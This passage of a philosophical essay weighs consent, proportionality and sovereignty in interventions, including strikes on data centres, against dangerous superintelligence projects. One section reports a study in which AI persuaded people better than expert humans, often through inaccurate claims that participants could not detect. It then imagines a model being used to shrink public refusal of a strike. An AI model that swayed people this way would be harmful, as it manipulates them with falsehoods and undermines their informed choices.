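| People reject the risk and accept the defence, but the host state refuses | The intervener has the backing of those it defends, but force still violates the host's territory |
| People reject both the risk and the defence | The developer wrongs them, but the intervener cannot justify force by the good it would do them |
| The host state agrees to the force, but the people in danger refuse it | The attack does not violate the host's sovereignty, but the people's refusal still counts |
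| Voters in the host state accept the risk, but people abroad do not | The vote may bind fellow citizens, but foreigners keep their complaint |

McMahan (2009), in *Humanitarian intervention, consent, and proportionality*, counts force used with the host government's consent as assistance, not intervention. If a small country found a dangerous project on its soil and asked a stronger ally to disable the chips, the ally would not be violating the country's sovereignty.

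But a government does not always speak for its people. Renzo argues in *Revolution and Intervention* that the right of self-determination belongs to the political community, and that a state only exercises it on their behalf. He thinks the Egyptian state may have lost its right against intervention when it abused its citizens, but that Egyptians still have theirs. Likewise, a government that took bribes from a developer might have no standing to object to a raid, but its citizens still would. A host state's invitation also cannot give consent for people in a neighboring country who might die in a retaliatory strike.

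### Hansson's dilemma

A doctor needs each patient's informed consent, and any patient can refuse. It seems natural to require an AI company to get the same consent from the people it puts at risk. Häggström notes that even the reckless taxi driver in his example asks the passengers before trying to jump the bridge. By contrast, he says, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives he may be risking.

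The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson found a dilemma in extending informed consent to large engineering projects, and Häggström applies it to AI. If every affected person has a veto, no project that affects many people can go ahead. If just one person in a million objected to a new AI model, there would be 8,000 vetoes. The same rule would have stopped much of the technological progress that has made people richer. But if a project can go ahead over some people's objections, Hansson thinks the arrangement shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

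Häggström accepts that the medical idea of consent does not fit decisions on this scale, but he thinks companies still need collective consent, given democratically by the population at large. They would need it even if nothing went catastrophically wrong, because success would also upend the labour market and transform the rest of society. He thinks getting this consent would take elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters understood it, and in 2025 he saw no such campaigns and no such understanding among voters.

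Collective consent accepts that some people will be outvoted, rather than escaping the dilemma. Democracies often impose risks on outvoted minorities, for instance by building motorways. It is reasonable to expect the minority to accept this partly because it can campaign to reverse the decision. That reason does not apply to extinction, since there would be no later election. A bare majority therefore seems too little to approve a risk of extinction, although Häggström does not say how large a majority he would require.

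### People who have no vote

An American AI company could kill people in every country, but an American election, however well informed, would give a say to only about 4% of the people at risk. The other 96% live under other governments.

Political theorists use the term "demos problem" for the difficulty of deciding who should vote. Parry illustrates it with a proposal to cap footballers' salaries in Britain. Fans of the richest clubs would vote against the cap, fans of all clubs together would vote for it, and the British public as a whole might vote against it because they want the best players in their league. A vote cannot settle which of these groups should decide, because people would first have to agree on who could take part in that vote.

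For humanitarian intervention, Parry considers giving a say to all members of the target state, only the victims, or everyone the intervention would significantly affect. If all members had a say and France wanted to stop paramilitary massacres in Northern Ireland, voters in England could block the rescue because they outnumber voters in Northern Ireland, even if every civilian there wanted it. Giving only the victims a say ignores bystanders who might lose their homes or be killed in the fighting. Including everyone affected avoids both problems, but then there is no good reason to exclude people in neighbouring countries, whom an intervention can also harm.

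By that reasoning, everyone on Earth has a claim to a say in whether a company builds ASI. Giving more votes to people with more at stake would not give Americans extra votes, because everyone could lose their life. If anything, it would favour people in poor countries, who face the same danger and may have to wait longest for the benefits.

No institution could hold such a vote. Governments could consent by treaty on their peoples' behalf, but many governments are unelected, and even elected ones rarely campaign on AI. No developer can therefore meet Häggström's standard at present. This is a good reason for host states to restrain their developers, but it does not entitle other states to attack. Coal-fired power stations also harm foreigners who have no vote, and almost nobody thinks this alone justifies bombing the power stations.

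The dilemma also applies to interveners. A strike that might start a nuclear war imposes a risk on billions of people who cannot opt out. The intervener could answer that it is lowering the total risk, but developers make a similar argument when they promise that AI will cure diseases. If an expected benefit does not excuse developers from needing consent, it does not excuse interveners either.

### Why a competent person may refuse rescue

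Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, imagines a man in a lift whose cable an attacker is sawing through. A passer-by with a rifle could save him by shooting the attacker. The man is committed to non-violence and tells her not to shoot. Many philosophers think she must not, even though the attacker would have no right to complain if she did.

The victim does not have to consent, as long as he has not validly refused. If the man were asleep, the passer-by could shoot without asking him. His refusal is valid only if he is competent and adequately informed, and nobody forced him to refuse. Philosophers disagree about whether a silly or immoral reason would also make it invalid.

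Seth Lazar objects that a person's life is valuable whatever he says about it, so anyone who can save him may do so. Parry replies with the case of a patient who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. That patient's life is valuable too, and the doctor could save it without killing anyone, but giving the transfusion would clearly be wrong.

In Parry's account, the passer-by may shoot only if the attacker has lost his right not to be shot and there is a good enough reason to shoot him. Normally the reason is that it will save the victim's life. A victim who refuses help removes that reason, because people control whether others may appeal to their good to justify an act, much as they control the use of their property. Parry calls this control the Power of Prudential Exclusion.

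Parry supports the idea with two hospital cases. It is wrong for a doctor to save Bob's life by pumping a medicinal gas into his room when Bob has refused it for religious reasons. But it may be permissible to pump the same gas into a ward to save Dave from a lifelong illness, even though Bob, who is in the next bed with a slipped disc, has to breathe it too. Bob suffers the same intrusion in both cases, and the good at stake is greater in the first, where his own life is in danger. Parry's explanation is that the doctor may justify the intrusion by appealing to Dave's good but not to Bob's.

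The passer-by might say that she is shooting to prevent an injustice, not to benefit the victim. Parry doubts that this is a strong enough reason to kill. Suppose she can stop only one of two falling rocks. The wind dislodged the first, which will kill one person and break another's leg. A murderer pushed the second, which will kill one person. It seems clear that she should stop the first rock, so preventing murder as such is not a very strong reason. But it may be enough to justify a minor harm, such as spraining the attacker's wrist.

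This exception matters for AI because a regulator that orders a company to disclose test results or pause a training run does the company little harm. The regulator could defend the order on the grounds that endangering people is wrong, without relying on any benefit to those who object. The more destructive the measure, the more the intervener has to rely on its benefits to the people being protected, and the more their refusal matters.

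### When the people in danger disagree

In another version of the lift case, there are five people in the lift. Four refuse rescue because they oppose violence, and the fifth wants to live. Most people think the passer-by may shoot, which is a problem for the view that the majority should decide. The philosophers Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman, who devised an earlier version of this case, doubt that a group can make this decision for its members when their basic rights are at stake. *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent* (Bowen 2021) recounts another of their examples. If the Confederacy had won its independence and kept slavery, they think the North could justifiably have intervened without first establishing that most slaves wanted it to.

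Some philosophers conclude that when a group is in danger, its consent has almost no independent effect on whether intervention is justified. McMahan holds that the usual conditions for intervention, especially proportionality, already serve the purpose of a consent requirement. Widespread opposition can still be evidence that an intervention will fail, but on this view the victims' refusal could make rescue wrong in itself only if it were unanimous. No large group can refuse unanimously, because it will include young children who cannot validly refuse.

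Renzo lists Fernando Tesón among those who required the individual victims to consent, but also cites later work in which Tesón takes the other side, arguing that whatever makes a revolution permissible makes intervention permissible too. James Pattison gives consent more weight, arguing that an intervention is more likely to succeed if the local population supports it. Parry also draws on Pattison for the claim that people in neighbouring countries and taxpayers in the intervening state may deserve a say.

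Bowen thinks that Altman and Wellman's objection would count against any rule that gives weight to refusal, since every such rule lets some people affect whether others are saved. If a quarter of the victims had to agree, 76% could block the rescue. He does not find this objectionable in itself, because people can agree on the facts and still reasonably disagree about which risks to take. Under a dictator, some would choose a poor but fairly stable life over a war that might free them or kill their children, and an outsider who calculates that the war is worth it makes that choice for them.

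For Renzo, what matters is the consent of the political community, not a count of individuals' views. A colonial power that respected everyone's basic rights would still wrong the people it ruled by denying them self-government. For the same reason, he thinks outsiders need a community's agreement before they intervene against ordinary oppression. People forfeit their say if they take part in the oppression or could have helped prevent it without undue sacrifice. Opposition counts only if it rests on acceptable moral reasons, such as pacifism or fear for valuable local practices. The need for agreement can be outweighed, but even then the intervener may owe an apology or compensation, and it should accept a more burdensome alternative to war if one is available.

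This account is hard to apply to AI. Renzo restricts it to cases involving a single political community, and humanity is not one. In his example, Canada may not invade the United States to stop health and criminal justice policies that violate Americans' basic rights. But those policies mainly harm Americans, whereas an American ASI could kill Canadians. Renzo also says that neither individuals nor groups may pursue their goals by wrongfully harming others, so an American vote to build ASI would not oblige Canadians to accept the danger.

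Renzo lifts the constraint in supreme emergencies such as genocide, and human extinction would certainly be grave enough to qualify. But he makes this exception because mass atrocities usually destroy a people's ability to make decisions together. A country whose companies are training dangerous models may still have free elections and a lively press, so by his reasoning the exception might not apply until the AI disaster had begun.

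### How a refusal changes the calculation

Parry argues that the benefit to someone who validly refuses defence cannot help to justify harm to innocent people. He rejects both majority rule and the view that one willing victim is enough, and instead makes consent part of proportionality. The rescuer counts only the benefits to people who have not refused, and asks whether those benefits are large enough to justify all the harm the rescue would cause.

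Suppose that the passer-by has only a grenade, and that the explosion would also kill an innocent bystander. Suppose too that killing one innocent person as a side effect is permissible only if it saves at least five. If none of the five people in the lift refuses her help, she may throw the grenade. If one of them, whom Parry calls Rafi, validly refuses, only four lives count towards the required five, so she may not throw it, even though the other four want her to save them.

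The rule can be written as:

*N* − *R* ≥ *k* × *H*

Here *N* is the number of people the rescue would save, *R* the number of them who refuse, *H* the number of innocent people the rescue would kill, and *k* the number of lives that must be saved for each innocent person killed. Parry uses five for *k* only as an illustration.

| People saved (*N*) | Refuse (*R*) | Count | Innocents killed (*H*) | Needed if *k* = 5 | Result |
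|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 | Permissible |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | Impermissible |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 1 | 5 | Permissible |
| 500 | 300 | 200 | 50 | 250 | Impermissible |

No fixed percentage of refusals determines whether a rescue is justified. In the table, refusal by 20% of the victims blocks one rescue, while refusal by 80% does not block another. Parry adds in his textbook that consent can make a rescue easier to justify. If the bystander is willing to risk injury for the sake of the five, the risk to him should count for less.

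Bowen objects that Parry's suggestion to treat people who refuse a rescue almost as if they did not exist overlooks the harm the rescue may do to them. Bowen imagines an attacker who is about to paralyse five people from the waist down. Shooting him would expose the victims to a 10% risk of death, and three of them refuse. The rescuer then cannot use the benefit to those three as a justification, and she must also count the danger to them as she would danger to bystanders. Saving two people from paralysis does not seem enough to justify exposing three others to a 10% risk of death against their will.

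Bowen applies the same reasoning to how an intervener fights. Pilots who fly high are safer from anti-aircraft fire, but they bomb less accurately and kill more civilians. Bowen thinks they may shift some risk in this way onto people who want the intervention, but over a region whose people have refused it, they should normally fly as low as they would over a neutral country. An intervener planning to disable a data centre would likewise owe extra care to neighbours who had refused. If a raid would be safer for the neighbours than a missile but more dangerous for the intervener's own soldiers, the intervener could not justify choosing the missile by arguing that the neighbours would also be safer from ASI.

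### When the threat is to everyone

The bystander in Parry's examples is outside the lift and so not in danger, but human extinction threatens everyone. So many people are in danger that refusals of consent may also hardly matter.

If *k* is five, a strike that would kill 500 people and reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point has to save 2,500 expected lives. Each person who does not refuse contributes one hundredth of a life, so 250,000 such people are enough, or about 0.003% of humanity. Nearly everyone on Earth could refuse, and the strike would still pass Parry's test. This result has all the problems of relying on expected deaths. Even so, if the harm of an attack stays local, a test that only subtracts refusals places almost no limit on what may be done to prevent extinction.

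The result is very different if the attack could start a world war. Suppose that it would lower the risk of extinction by four percentage points but add a 1.5-point risk of an equally grave war, as in the earlier example in which rivals are also bound. Let *q* be the share of humanity that refuses, and assume that everyone else accepts the plan and its risks. If the intervener follows Bowen and counts the danger to those who refuse as harm to bystanders, the attack is permissible only if:

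4 × (1 − *q*) ≥ 5 × 1.5 × *q*

So *q* cannot exceed about 35%. The figures are illustrative, but they show why consent matters most for interventions that could escalate. They also show why Bowen's correction is important, since leaving the people who refused out of the calculation would also leave out the danger of war to them.

More troublingly, a refusal can also leave other people exposed. Because Rafi refuses, four people who want to live will die. Parry denies that Rafi has a duty to let the passer-by use his good, which would make his refusal ineffective. He imagines a trolley that will kill four people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Saving four is not enough to justify diverting it, but saving five would be. A man named Barry could make it five by joining the four on the track, but it would be absurd to think he had any reason to do so. Parry concludes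 that nobody has a reason to create a justification for killing an innocent person. The claims of the four have already been weighed against the bystander's and were outweighed, so using them again to put pressure on Barry or Rafi would count them twice.

The comparison with Barry is not entirely convincing. Barry would have to add a new potential victim, whereas Rafi is already in the lift. On Parry's own standard, silence is not refusal, so the rescue is permissible until Rafi speaks, and the claims of the other four are defeated only by what he says. Parry could correctly answer that the bystander's life gives Rafi a good reason to speak, but that does not show that the four have no complaint against him.

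If everyone is in danger, that complaint comes from billions of people. It seems implausible that a minority could oblige the rest of humanity to accept extinction by refusing to be saved, but they could more plausibly insist that nobody expose them to a nuclear war for a small or doubtful reduction in risk. The right to refuse protection is therefore most persuasive here as a right not to be exposed to the intervention's own dangers, which is Bowen's addition.

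Many people would refuse for a different reason from Rafi's. He knows that the cable is being cut, whereas someone who opposes a strike on a data centre may not believe that AI is dangerous. Experts themselves disagree about the danger, so scepticism alone should not make a refusal invalid. An intervener will be inclined to dismiss sceptics as uninformed, but if it dismisses everyone who disputes its forecast, only people who already agree with it can validly refuse, and the test becomes worthless. Discounting a refusal would be more reasonable if it rested on a demonstrable falsehood, such as a developer's forged test results.

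### What publics have said

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably. Its signatories include Bengio and his fellow AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

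The condition concerns consent to the developer's risk. It makes prohibition the default, so people who remain unpersuaded do not have to act to stop the project. The statement does not specify which public has to agree, how large a majority would be enough, how to measure agreement, or what governments may do to a developer that ignores the ban. Its signatories chose to sign, so their number does not show what the general public thinks.

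Representative polls are better evidence. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible. In January 2025 YouGov polled about 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, another campaign group, and found that 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% supported outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans". Both sponsors want tighter limits on AI, and respondents may take "superhuman" AI to mean anything from a better chatbot to a machine that takes over the world. But the majorities are large enough to make it difficult for a developer to claim that the American or British public has accepted the risk.

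These answers are not consent to sabotage or force. Consent is permission for a particular act by a particular person, so someone who wants a law against superhuman AI has not agreed to let a foreign air force enforce it. The American and British questions did not mention bombing, civilian deaths or the risk of war. A respondent who wanted to avoid danger peacefully could support a ban and oppose an attack.

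Consent also depends on who would intervene. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries how much they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the US and 27% China. Many people who would accept an order from the EU might therefore refuse the same order from the US or China. Since trust in these powers to regulate AI is limited, it would be rash to assume that most people would trust them to bomb data centres.

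Pollsters asking whether people consent to being defended would have to name the intervener and the measure, and state the expected deaths, the chance of success and the risk of retaliation. They would also need to record how many people refuse, because on Parry's account a majority in favour does not allow the intervener to count the benefits that the minority has ruled out. Even then, people's answers to a hypothetical question are only evidence of what they would say if the decision were real.

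Public protest comes closer to an actual refusal. When demonstrators in Britain marched against the invasion of Iraq in 2003 under the slogan "Not in My Name", their government was arguing that the war would help protect them from terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Parry suggests that the demonstrators were also refusing this protection, which may have made the war harder to justify because the government could no longer count the benefit to them. Marching against a planned strike on an AI project could have the same effect, but only if people heard about the plan in time and lived somewhere they could march.

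## When affected people cannot express a view

Young children and people not yet born would lose everything if an AI project caused human extinction, but no poll or election can include them. A citizen of a dictatorship may have firm opinions but be afraid to state them. Other people have never heard of the project, have formed their opinions while talking to a persuasive chatbot, or would have to answer within hours. These problems have different remedies, and an intervener that treats them all alike may give up on people it could still ask.

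### Why people cannot answer

A two-year-old cannot express a view on whether to coerce an AI developer, and neither can someone born in 2080, so other people have to judge what would be good for them. The child has parents who know her, and in 16 years she will be able to say whether they chose well. Nobody knows the person born in 2080, or even whether that person will exist, which depends partly on what people do now.

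Repression silences people who have a view on intervention. Parry (2025), in *Intervention and Consent*, points out that people who can discuss politics freely are unlikely to need rescuing. Interveners therefore need a safer way to ask, and Parry suggests that smartphones may let them reach people directly and that abuses lasting many years leave time to do so.

Survey researchers can also hide individual answers with a list experiment. They read four harmless statements to half of the respondents and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half hear the same four and a fifth that is dangerous to endorse, such as "I would welcome foreign action against our government's weapons laboratories". A person's total hardly ever reveals whether they agree with the fifth statement. But if the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 40% of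 people agree with the fifth.

Even openly stated views may be worthless. A government can threaten citizens who would welcome intervention, and Parry notes that groups campaigning for intervention may frighten people into welcoming it. In his hardest example, North Koreans overwhelmingly refuse rescue because they believe the Kim family has a divine right to rule them. He finds it implausible that this refusal could make intervention wrong. But he also describes a dilemma, drawn partly from the philosopher Carla Bagnoli. It seems disrespectful to tell oppressed people that they are not competent to decide about their own lives, but it may be even more disrespectful to let them suffer because of a choice that oppression has distorted.

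Secrecy is easier to remedy, in principle, because anyone who knows about a project can tell the people it endangers. An intervener may have good reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting a spy inside the project. But a government that chose not to tell people has helped keep them silent, so it is in a poor position to treat their silence as acceptance.

An emergency leaves no time to ask people about the particular case, but a government has usually had time to ask about similar cases beforehand. People have argued publicly about bombing AI data centres since 2023, so a government could already have asked its citizens which measures they would accept and how great the danger would have to be. If it never did, the emergency is a weaker excuse for acting without their views.

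### When AI has shaped the answer

People whom a chatbot has persuaded can still express a view, but it may be hard to know how much weight to give it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI can be in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data. They first released the study in June 2026 and have since extended it.

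In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among participants who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

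| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. 43 of them returned after another eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers cut its replies from about 294 words to 55 and made it spend about 90 seconds on each.

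Hackenburg and colleagues think that speed matters because it lets the AI make more factual claims, about 37 per conversation versus 12 when they slowed it down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

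In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by less than 7 pence.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 participants from the first three experiments for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers discussing ordinary policy, so nobody knows how far the results apply to a decision about risking their lives.

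Even a temporary change could decide a vote or a poll. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it. Suppose that 60% of a population refuse a planned strike, and that each of them has one conversation with a model that argues for it. If 48% of them changed sides and nobody moved the other way, refusal would fall to about 31%, just below the limit of about 35% in the earlier example of a strike that could start a war. A developer could use the same method to win acceptance for its project, and would have the advantage of deciding which positions its models argue for.

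Persuasion alone does not make an answer invalid. Someone who changes her mind because an AI gave her accurate information is better informed, and an intervener that dismissed everyone who uses a chatbot would soon have too few people to ask. An answer deserves less weight if it rests on false claims, or if the developer or the intervener secretly controlled the model that influenced it. The follow-up results suggest asking again some months later as one remedy. This may not work if the conversations continue, because the study did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

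### What silence implies

Some philosophers hold that only a refusal can block a rescue, so the consent test doesn't apply when people say nothing, and intervention is easier to justify. Parry gives a good reason for this rule. Without it, a government could make rescue wrong simply by stopping its victims from asking for it. He also quotes Cécile Fabre, who argues that insisting on explicit consent would deny protection to very young children and to people suffering too much to make themselves heard.

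Others hold that intervention requires stronger evidence when the affected people cannot express a view, because the intervener is speaking for people who cannot correct it. Renzo, whose view Parry describes, denies that such people may be rescued by default and holds that the intervener must still consider what they said in the past and what they would say now. Renzo (2018) therefore argues for tighter limits than Allen Buchanan, who thinks outsiders often have reason to disregard an oppressed population's consent and intervene before a revolution starts. McMahan gives consent almost no independent role if the facts are known, but *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* notes that he concedes it may matter when they are uncertain. That concession may apply to a future ASI, because the facts about it are very uncertain.

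Bowen takes a position in between. He lets a rescuer presume the consent of someone who cannot give or refuse it. His conditions include that the rescue is expected to spare the person a serious harm and that there is no evidence she would refuse. In one of his cases, an attacker has a 99% chance of paralysing a victim from the waist down, and shooting him has a 5% chance of leaving her without the use of an arm. The rescuer may shoot if she is unconscious, but not if she has competently refused.

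The disagreement can change the verdict on an intervention. Take again the strike that becomes impermissible once about 35% of humanity refuse it. Suppose that 10% have refused openly, 40% have accepted and 50% cannot answer. If silence counts as acceptance, refusal stands at 10% and the strike easily passes. If the intervener has to estimate what the silent people would say, and *p* is the share of them who would refuse, the condition is:

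10% + (50% × *p*) ≤ 35%

The strike then passes only if no more than about half of the silent people would refuse.

The argument about oppressive governments shows that a regime should not be able to protect itself by silencing its people, but those people should not lose protection because they were silenced. If silence counted as full acceptance, a foreign air force could take greater risks with the citizens of a dictatorship than with people who were free to refuse. Bowen does not resolve this problem, because he argues that interveners owe people who refuse as much care as they owe bystanders but explicitly leaves out people who are unable to consent, such as children.

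A more convincing view is that silent people have no veto, but the intervener must find out what it can about their wishes. How much it must find out depends on what it plans to do. Parry suggests that the absence of an overwhelming refusal may be enough if the abuses are extreme, the intervention poses no great risk to the population, and it only stops the immediate abuses. Explicit consent might be necessary for a riskier intervention or a long occupation. By this standard, a government could cut off a data centre's power on fairly thin evidence of what people want, but a strike that might start a nuclear war would need much stronger evidence. If the strike needed explicit consent, silence would rule it out, so the intervener has to rely on a substitute for consent.

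### Presumed consent

Suppose a government that jails its critics is secretly training an ASI at a military site. A foreign government finds out and considers either cutting the site's power with a cyber operation or destroying the site with missiles. The missile strike would kill about 500 people and might start a war. The 50 million citizens of the country training the ASI do not know about the project, and they could not safely object if they did.

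Presumed consent is a judgement, based on evidence about actual people, that they would agree if they could be asked. Doctors rely on something like it when they give blood to an unconscious patient. But Parry discusses Renzo's example of a patient who refuses transfusions on religious grounds and has a tattoo to that effect. It would be wrong to give him blood. Even without the tattoo, a doctor who knows the patient's faith and can confidently predict that he would refuse should act on that prediction, not on her own view of what is best for him.

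A country can leave similar instructions in a treaty that says who may intervene, and by what means, if its people lose the ability to govern themselves. A country that ratified MIRI's draft treaty would have accepted Protective Actions in advance. Parry thinks that anyone who values consent should want more ways for communities to record such wishes. *Helping Buchanan on Helping the Rebels* (2019) objects that Renzo's argument treats a group's self-determination too much like an individual's. One difference is that the patient chose his own tattoo, whereas many citizens may not have been born when their government signed a treaty.

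The government with the secret project has signed nothing, so the foreign government must rely on what it knows of the citizens' values. It can be fairly sure that most of them want to live, but much less sure that they would prefer a missile strike by an old enemy to a danger they had only just heard about.

The outside party also has to look for signs that the affected people would refuse. Bowen requires that the rescuer have no evidence of a likely refusal, but a rescuer who never looks for evidence meets that condition too easily. A doctor can at least check the patient's medical records and ask his family.

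Presuming the consent of 50 million people also differs from presuming that of one patient, because some of them would certainly refuse. If the evidence suggests that 30% would, that is about 15 million people, and the foreign government cannot identify them. Since it cannot give extra care only to those people, it should give it to everyone near the site.

### Hypothetical consent

An intervener that relies on hypothetical consent treats people as agreeing because reasonable people in their place would agree. Judges reason similarly when they decide what medical treatment is in the best interests of a baby, who has no past wishes or settled values to consult. The method also works for people not yet born, about whom there is no individual evidence. Renzo uses the term "hypothetical consent" for a prediction based on a community's own values, which is closer to presumed consent.

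The weakness of relying on hypothetical consent is that nobody has agreed to anything. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection to theories that base political duties on an imaginary contract, saying that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Saying that reasonable people would accept a strike mostly amounts to saying that the strike is reasonable, which the intervener already believed.

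In the secret-project case, it is hard to imagine a reasonable citizen objecting to a harmless power cut at a site that had a serious chance of killing her. But reasonable people could disagree about the missiles, because some would accept a risk of war to avoid a risk of extinction and others would not. Hypothetical consent therefore supports the power cut, which was fairly easy to justify anyway, and leaves the question of the missiles open.

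### Appointed proxies

Parents and guardians make medical decisions for children and for some adults who cannot decide for themselves. They have this authority because they usually know the person and have a duty to act in her interests. Courts can overrule them, and have done so when parents refused a life-saving blood transfusion for a child.

Some governments have appointed officials to speak for future people. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies but cannot veto their decisions. Hungary created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2008, but in 2012 it made the post a deputy to its general ombudsman. Future people cannot dismiss an official who misjudges what they would want, or stop current politicians from weakening the office.

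A proxy for the citizens in the secret-project case would have the opposite problem, since both governments would want to choose one. The citizens' own government would pick a loyal official who said the nation was proud of its scientists. The foreign government would be tempted to pick an exiled politician who hoped to return to power. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American-funded exile group led by Ahmed Chalabi lobbied for the war and put forward defectors whose claims about weapons turned out to be false. A proxy whom neither government had chosen or paid would be more credible, but would still have to guess the views of 50 million strangers.

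### Exiles and people with similar experience

Asking a large number of people avoids dependence on one representative. Parry considers three groups:

- a representative sample of the population itself
- members of the population who live abroad
- people elsewhere who have suffered similar abuses and lived through an intervention, such as the Liberians whom researchers surveyed about UN peacekeepers

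People who are easier for an intervener to reach tend to be less representative of the population whose views it wants to know. Exiles, for example, are safer from censorship and threats, but many left because they disagreed with the government. Parry notes that Cubans and Iranians in the United States often have different political opinions from typical citizens of Cuba and Iran. Exiles also do not have to live with the consequences of a failed intervention.

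Researchers can correct for part of this. Suppose that 80% of exiles say they would accept a strike on a dangerous military project, including 90% of those who oppose the government and 30% of those who support it. About five in six of the exiles must then be opponents. If only 40% of people at home oppose the government, the same answers imply much lower support there:

(0.4 × 90%) + (0.6 × 30%) = 54%

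Even this figure is probably too high, because the missiles would not land near the exiles. The foreign government could commission such a survey without revealing the secret project if it asked about dangerous military laboratories in general. The answers would be less exact, since people who accept an attack on a nuclear laboratory may not accept one on a data centre.

Nobody has yet lived through an intervention against an ASI project, so an intervener cannot ask people with truly similar experience. Iranians who lived near the nuclear sites bombed in 2025 could describe being close to such a strike, but not how people would feel about the danger from ASI.

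### Approval after the event

An intervener might say that people will be glad it acted once they understand what it did. In the 1970s, the American psychiatrist Alan Stone defended some compulsory treatment by arguing that patients would be grateful when they recovered. A patient's gratitude can be evidence about whether the doctors judged the patient's wishes correctly, but it cannot authorise a treatment that has already taken place.

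This evidence is poor if the intervention determines who is left to give it. Suppose that 10,000 people live near the secret site. The missiles kill 500 of them and drive 3,000 from their homes. A year later, 70% of the 6,500 who remain approve of the strike. If only 20% of the displaced approve, and none of the dead would have, approval among the original residents is:

(4,550 + 600 + 0) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 52%

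The intervention also affects what the survivors know. The strike may have destroyed the evidence of how dangerous the project was, and the foreign government may keep its intelligence secret. Survivors may blame a justified intervener because they never saw the catastrophe it prevented. If the project was harmless, the official explanation may still convince them that they narrowly escaped a catastrophe.

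Affected people may also not be free to speak. If their government survives the strike, people who approve of the strike risk prison for saying so. If the government falls, its former supporters may keep quiet.

Buchanan proposes asking the affected people in the middle of an intervention instead of at the end. In his example, which Parry quotes, the intervener imposes a ceasefire, separates the two sides and then finds out what the population wants. The intervener may take this limited step without consent, but needs explicit and valid consent to go much further. Parry worries that by then the intervener may already have done everything that its just cause allows.

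For an AI project, this worry counts in the plan's favour. The foreign government could cut the site's power, publish its evidence and ask for inspections. If these steps removed the danger, it would not need the missiles. They would also end the secrecy and give people in other countries time to answer, but they would not let citizens of the project's own country speak freely. The foreign government would probably have to overthrow their government or occupy the country to achieve that, and doing so would require far stronger evidence of consent than cutting the power would.

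Asking affected people for their view is also pointless if the intervener would ignore the answer. According to Renzo, Buchanan argues that outsiders may sometimes use force to overturn a newly liberated people's democratic choice of constitution and impose a particular form of democratic government, if the people's future self-determination depends on it.

### Speaking for future people

A developer that says future people will thank it for building ASI is claiming the consent of people who cannot speak, and an intervener that says it is protecting them makes the same kind of claim. Neither has any evidence about the individuals concerned, and later gratitude would not prove either right.

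Whether an ASI has a 10% or a 50% chance of killing everyone, people will be alive to thank the developer if it doesn't. Their gratitude cannot show that the gamble was justified, because only survivors can give thanks. Likewise, an intervener that narrowly avoids a nuclear war can expect thanks only because the war did not happen.

It is unclear whether future people can even be better off because of such a decision. A war changes who meets whom and when they have children, so it soon changes which children are born. Bowen therefore thinks nobody can say a war will be better for its supporters' particular grandchildren, and he leaves the problem aside. An ASI that transformed society would also change who was born. Many of the people born after that transformation might be glad to exist, as might those born after a successful halt.

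Both parties have a stronger case if they speak for people alive now, but they then have to address evidence that those people would refuse. A developer can argue that AI would spare people serious harm by curing diseases, which might meet one of Bowen's two conditions for presuming consent. The other condition is that there is no evidence people would refuse, but opinion polls already suggest that many would. An intervener can cite the same polls as evidence that people want protection, but the polls don't show that people would accept missiles as the means.

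Speaking for people is easier to defend if they will still be able to decide for themselves later. A guardian can postpone a risky operation so that a child can choose when she is 18. Similarly, if a developer pauses, or an intervener stops the developer without starting a war, later generations can still decide to build ASI, which they could not do if humanity were extinct.

Some children cannot wait for an operation, however, and during a pause in AI development, some patients alive today may die of diseases that AI could have cured. They never get to decide either. A developer that appeals to those patients would have to show that finding the cures requires a system that could kill everyone, rather than a more limited one.

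## Who may authorise intervention, and who answers for mistakes

Suppose an AI project is as dangerous as its critics fear, milder measures have failed, and cutting the power would stop it without hurting anyone. A wealthy woman who sincerely fears ASI hires hackers to do it. She may have done the right thing, but nobody gave her the authority to decide, and others just as sincere may act on much worse evidence.

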